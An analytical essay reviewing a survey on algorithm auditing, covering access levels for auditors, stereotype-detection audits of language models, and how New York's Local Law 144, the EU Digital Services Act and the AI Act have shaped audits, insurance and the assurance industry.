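Treleaven and his co-authors recommend more access where the risks are higher, which is sensible. But they consider Level 7 more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants, since outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property. The manufacturer's own people would therefore audit self-driving vehicles, about the most dangerous use in the table. Independence is the main reason to trust an audit, and the comparison with finance supports using outside auditors, since outside accountants routinely see a firm's confidential books under contract.

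Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who all have ties to the audit firm BABL AI, insist in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that auditors be external and have formal access. They count outside contractors as internal unless there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a ban on selling the client other services. They prefer that the company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, because people who run the tests may lack the distance to judge them. This would separate testing from auditing, whereas Holistic AI, by Kazim's description, does both. It also makes the auditor more dependent on what the company chooses to show, and Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

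### Language models

The notation behind the levels, with an input, a prediction and a right answer, suits systems that sort or score much better than general-purpose language models. If a manager asks a language model to write a reference for a job applicant, there is no right answer to mark the letter against. In training, the right answer was the next word of the text, but a model's accuracy at predicting words is little evidence of whether its references are fair. The same model also writes code and answers medical questions, so the auditor has to decide what to test before choosing a measure. Level 2 still works, since anyone can send prompts, but the step from Level 3 to Level 4 becomes mostly meaningless.

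Treleaven and his colleagues have since tried to get around this by training a second model to do the marking. For *HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2025), on which Treleaven is last author, they assembled 57,201 English sentences about gender, profession, nationality, race, religion and LGBTQ+ topics. The people labelling the sentences mostly agreed on which contained stereotypes (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then trained ALBERT-v2, a small language model, to detect whether a sentence contains a stereotype.

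ALBERT-v2 scored 81.5% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed stereotypes and false alarms. State-of-the-art large models reached only 68%, though the comparison probably favours ALBERT-v2 slightly because it was trained on this dataset. ALBERT-v2 also matched BERT, a larger related model, while producing 200 times less carbon dioxide. In the earlier preprint, King, Wu and colleagues (2024) also found that models trained on the whole dataset did better than models trained on its separate parts.

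The researchers next gave 16 large language models 1,050 neutral prompts each and measured how often the responses contained stereotypes. The rate fell by 23% from one generation of models to the next. Llama models had the highest rates, followed by Gemini, GPT and Claude.

This is a real audit of language models using only Level 2 access, and the downward trend is encouraging. But the detector makes a fair number of mistakes, and if it makes more of them on one model family's style of writing, the ranking could change. The explanations are even weaker. King and colleagues combined SHAP and LIME scores into a confidence measure, but it correlated only slightly with whether the detector was right (ρ = 0.18). The labels are also debatable, because King and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a stereotype can vary widely between cultures and individuals.

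### From audit trail to certificate

In the audit that Koshiyama and colleagues propose, certification requires test results, an assessment of governance (who answers for the system, and whether staff have the right training) and an assessment of the system's likely effects on people. These are then compared with general and sector-specific standards. The resulting documents form the audit trail, which serves as evidence for certification. For monitoring, Koshiyama and colleagues suggest traffic lights: green for a system that complies and performs well, amber for one that complies but performs poorly, and red for one that does not comply.

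A certificate might cover a whole system or a single vertical, such as privacy. It might also go to a person, either an engineer or a "responsible AI officer" modelled on the data protection officers many companies already have. Treleaven and his co-authors leave open who would issue certificates and whether the issuer should be separate from the auditor, which is a significant gap in a scheme meant to create trust.

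They also don't say exactly what a system must do to pass. Lam and colleagues, by contrast, require published criteria, each clear enough for the auditor to decide from evidence whether the system meets it. The system must meet every criterion, and at least part of the result must be public.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use Jakob Mökander's distinction between audits of a company's processes and audits of the technology itself. They argue that assurance needs both, and the 2024 survey also tries to cover both. Their assessors interview everyone from managers to end users and grade each stage of a system's life twice, once for the process and once for the outcome. The system then gets one of four overall grades, the lowest being "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Including this grade is clever because a company that withholds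 information gets a bad grade instead of a vaguer report.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents and on one for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that no fairness formula would detect, such as managers having pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. But the researchers collected no data on how either system performed, so they tested only the process half of their method. They also interviewed six experts. One found the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

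A certificate can also become outdated. Koshiyama and colleagues call for continuous monitoring and for new audits after updates, but Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that periodic audits cannot keep up with AI agents that may exist for only a few seconds. They want software to repeatedly check each claim about a system against its operating records and report whether the claim still holds. They reviewed 13 existing frameworks, including Akula and Garibay's version of the seven levels but not the survey by Treleaven and his co-authors, and found none that could support this process from end to end. Their own framework passed a benchmark that they had designed.

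## How have the authors' claims fared under New York and EU law?

Treleaven and his co-authors forecast that algorithm audits would become a legal requirement and that a new industry would grow up to supply them. The first part soon came true with New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act. Both laws were already public proposals when the preprint came out in 2021, so the forecast was well informed but not especially daring. Researchers have since collected a fair amount of evidence on the quality of the audits, mostly from New York.

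### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

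The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer with the hiring system from the earlier example could publish its impact ratio of 0.67 and keep using it. Lawmakers were relying on publicity, candidates' choices and the threat of discrimination suits under other laws.

The law also applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this narrow definition to industry lobbying.

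Calculating impact ratios arguably requires less access than Level 3 on the 2024 survey's scale, although its authors place Local Law 144 at Level 4. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a critique by Holistic AI staff including Koshiyama, uses a list of scores and each candidate's group, and doesn't require the true outcomes, the candidates' applications or any way to query the system. No level on the scale matches this access, since even Level 2 includes queries.

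Koshiyama and colleagues also thought that writing audits into law would keep decisions about access away from people without the technical knowledge to make them, but this didn't happen in New York. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access. In practice, access often depended on the software's vendor, which the law does not bind. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to hand over data and that non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle. One auditor noted that the rules barely cover sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results.

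### Few employers published anything

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job seeker might for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the audit reports. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about, say, warehouse work.

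The 5% rate doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law, because nobody outside the companies can tell why an employer has no published audit. It may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the research team emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using these tools for its New York jobs because of the law, which isn't necessarily an improvement, since nobody has audited its human recruiters.

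Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors had told the same research group that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company's lawyers might well recommend withholding a poor result, because a low published ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, while Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year.

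### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every report they could find. By November 2024 they had 44, containing 116 audits and covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

That seems to contradict the nine out of 386, but much of the difference may come from what each team counted. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, the chance of at least one low ratio would be

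1 − 0.977²³ ≈ 0.41

so about four audits in ten would contain one. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows that both findings can be true.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some candidates had not given their sex or race, and the auditor had to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all x missing candidates belonged to a single group:

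selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the hiring example, the system selected 20 of Group B's 100 applicants. If another 50 people had applied without stating their group, and all of them belonged to Group B, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 13% (20/150, if none of them were selected) to 47% (70/150, if all were). Compared with Group A's 30%, that gives an impact ratio between 0.44 and 1.56, a range too wide to be of much use. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers admit that the assumption about missing candidates is extreme. If those candidates resembled the others, the share would be 28%.

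The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real candidates when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, a random-number generator produced the candidates' scores, so the audit mainly tested the generator.

Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, more than any other auditor. Wright and colleagues single out Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease because it gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. They don't say why these were missing.

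### Holistic AI's objection to the median

Some tools score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. The city first proposed comparing groups' average scores for these tools, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi and colleagues argue that neither method detects bias reliably.

In one of their invented examples, two groups both average 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the standard deviations are 5 and 15, an employer that interviews only people who score above 60 would interview about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second, a ratio of 0.09.

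They also tested the median method on 77,460 real candidates, whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models. The company's cut-off was 50 out of 100. Checking each model for sex and ethnicity gave 20 cases. In three of them the ratio fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, and in a fourth it fell below 0.8 only at the median. In one of the three, the difference was small (0.79 against 0.80). In another, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.78 at the real cut-off and 0.88 at the median.

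The company's staff proposed two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Unless the auditor knows roughly how many candidates will get through, both give weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose. Filippi and colleagues accept that if the employer has a fixed cut-off, it is better to test at that cut-off. That would have made a good rule, but the city kept the median. Gerchick and colleagues later criticised the audits for using metrics that do not match how employers use the tools, which gives the objection support from outside the company.

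### The regulator's own audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

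DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A law firm has an interest in telling employers that their risk has gone up, but the counts come from the Comptroller. Based on those counts, part of the failure seems to lie in enforcement rather than in the idea of an audit. Better enforcement would not fix the narrow definition or the lack of a pass mark.

### The largest platforms in the EU

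The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit every year. As *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains, the auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a phrase from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), if the result is not positive, the platform must act on the auditor's recommendations.

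Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. An auditor testing how a platform recommends videos can therefore ask for much more than documents. Koshiyama and colleagues class these audits as Level 1, which understates the auditor's rights.

The article is also much stricter about independence than New York's law. An auditing firm must not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the year before or after the audit. A firm using Holistic AI's method, as Kazim described it, would probably break this rule.

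Much of the early work went to large accounting firms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studies four reports from the first round, totaling about 180 pages, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) lists others on search, maps, shopping and video services. The reports are public, though some, such as EY's on Pinterest, are redacted. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews, the consulting firms that offered audits under the Digital Services Act were not doing any under New York's law, so the "new industry" was in effect two industries, one of which already audited company accounts.

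It is hard to say how much the audits have changed the platforms' conduct. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, but the fine followed an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audits were due.

### Risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, covers many of the systems the survey discusses, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some others, such as chatbots, must tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face few new requirements, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

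Koshiyama and colleagues object to classifying risk by sector, which they say would make companies too cautious and autonomous systems too expensive. They say a simple chatbot for booking healthcare appointments, for example, might become uneconomic just because it counts as healthcare. They were criticising the Commission's 2020 white paper, but their objection doesn't fit even that very well. The white paper required both a risky sector and a risky use, and it said hospital appointment scheduling would not normally justify new law. The final Act mostly lists particular uses. Sorting emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, but an ordinary booking chatbot generally is not.

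The authors' own alternative is a matrix of risks:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Bias, safety, data protection | Breakdowns, the nature of a hack |
| Non-technical | Governance, oversight, lack of training | Loss of trust, reputation or skills; psychological and social effects |

The second column is a little odd, because listing a risk requires knowing about it. The authors presumably mean that a company can expect to be hacked without knowing how. They propose red teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for weaknesses that nobody has anticipated.

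Article 9 of the Act covers similar ground differently. The maker of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and repeat the process throughout the system's life, using what it learns after release. Article 9 does not cover risks to the company's own reputation, which the matrix includes. The Act also gives red teaming less weight than the authors do, since it expressly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models.

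The authors favour traffic-light ratings for monitoring, but a bias audit in New York gives reason for caution. Gerchick and colleagues found that every result on its green, yellow and red dashboard was green, and that the auditor had used only test data.

#### Who checks a high-risk system?

The maker of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the maker does this itself. Biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, need an outside assessor if the maker has not fully applied the official European standards. Products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, still need it.

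The authors' table of access levels recommends external audits for both recruitment and credit scoring, but European lawmakers took the opposite approach. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) contrasts the compulsory audits in New York and under the Digital Services Act with the AI Act's "predominantly self-regulatory obligations". Companies may still hire an auditor to help with the paperwork, but voluntary hiring supports an auditing industry less firmly than a legal duty does.

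The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendments also postponed the duties for AI in products that already had their own safety laws, to August 2, 2028. One reason for the delays was that the technical standards were late. The bans have applied since February 2025.

### Insurance without a mandate

In their post for the OECD's AI policy site, Koshiyama and colleagues predict a market for algorithm insurance, with premiums based on the risks an audit measures. They also expect indemnity insurance to become compulsory for high-risk sectors or uses, "in line with requirements under the EU AI Liability Directive".

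That directive was only a proposal. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the harm. It would not have required anyone to buy insurance, but the Commission was to consider such a requirement in a later review. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and withdrew it that October. A revised Product Liability Directive makes software companies liable, without proof of fault, for defective products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, but it doesn't require insurance either.

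A voluntary market for AI insurance does exist. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pays out when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This is close to what the authors had in mind, because the assessment sets the terms of the policy. Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

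### How big is the industry?

In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the country and adding about £1 billion a year to the economy. It thought this contribution could grow by roughly 18% a year to reach £6.5 billion by 2035. Growth at any steady percentage rate is exponential, so the authors' forecast of "exponential growth" is easy to satisfy. Only 84 of the 524 firms were specialists, and the total includes firms selling software tools and advice as well as audits. The market created by an audit law can be very small. Gerchick and colleagues found that just 11 auditors accounted for all the New York reports they located.

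### Outsiders inside the AI laboratories

Some of the deepest outside access now comes from agreements that AI companies make voluntarily. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) covers four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

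Anthropic has let outsiders in despite having valuable secrets to protect, which suggests that confidentiality is less of an obstacle to outside auditors than Koshiyama and colleagues supposed. Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas bank examiners come from a regulator.
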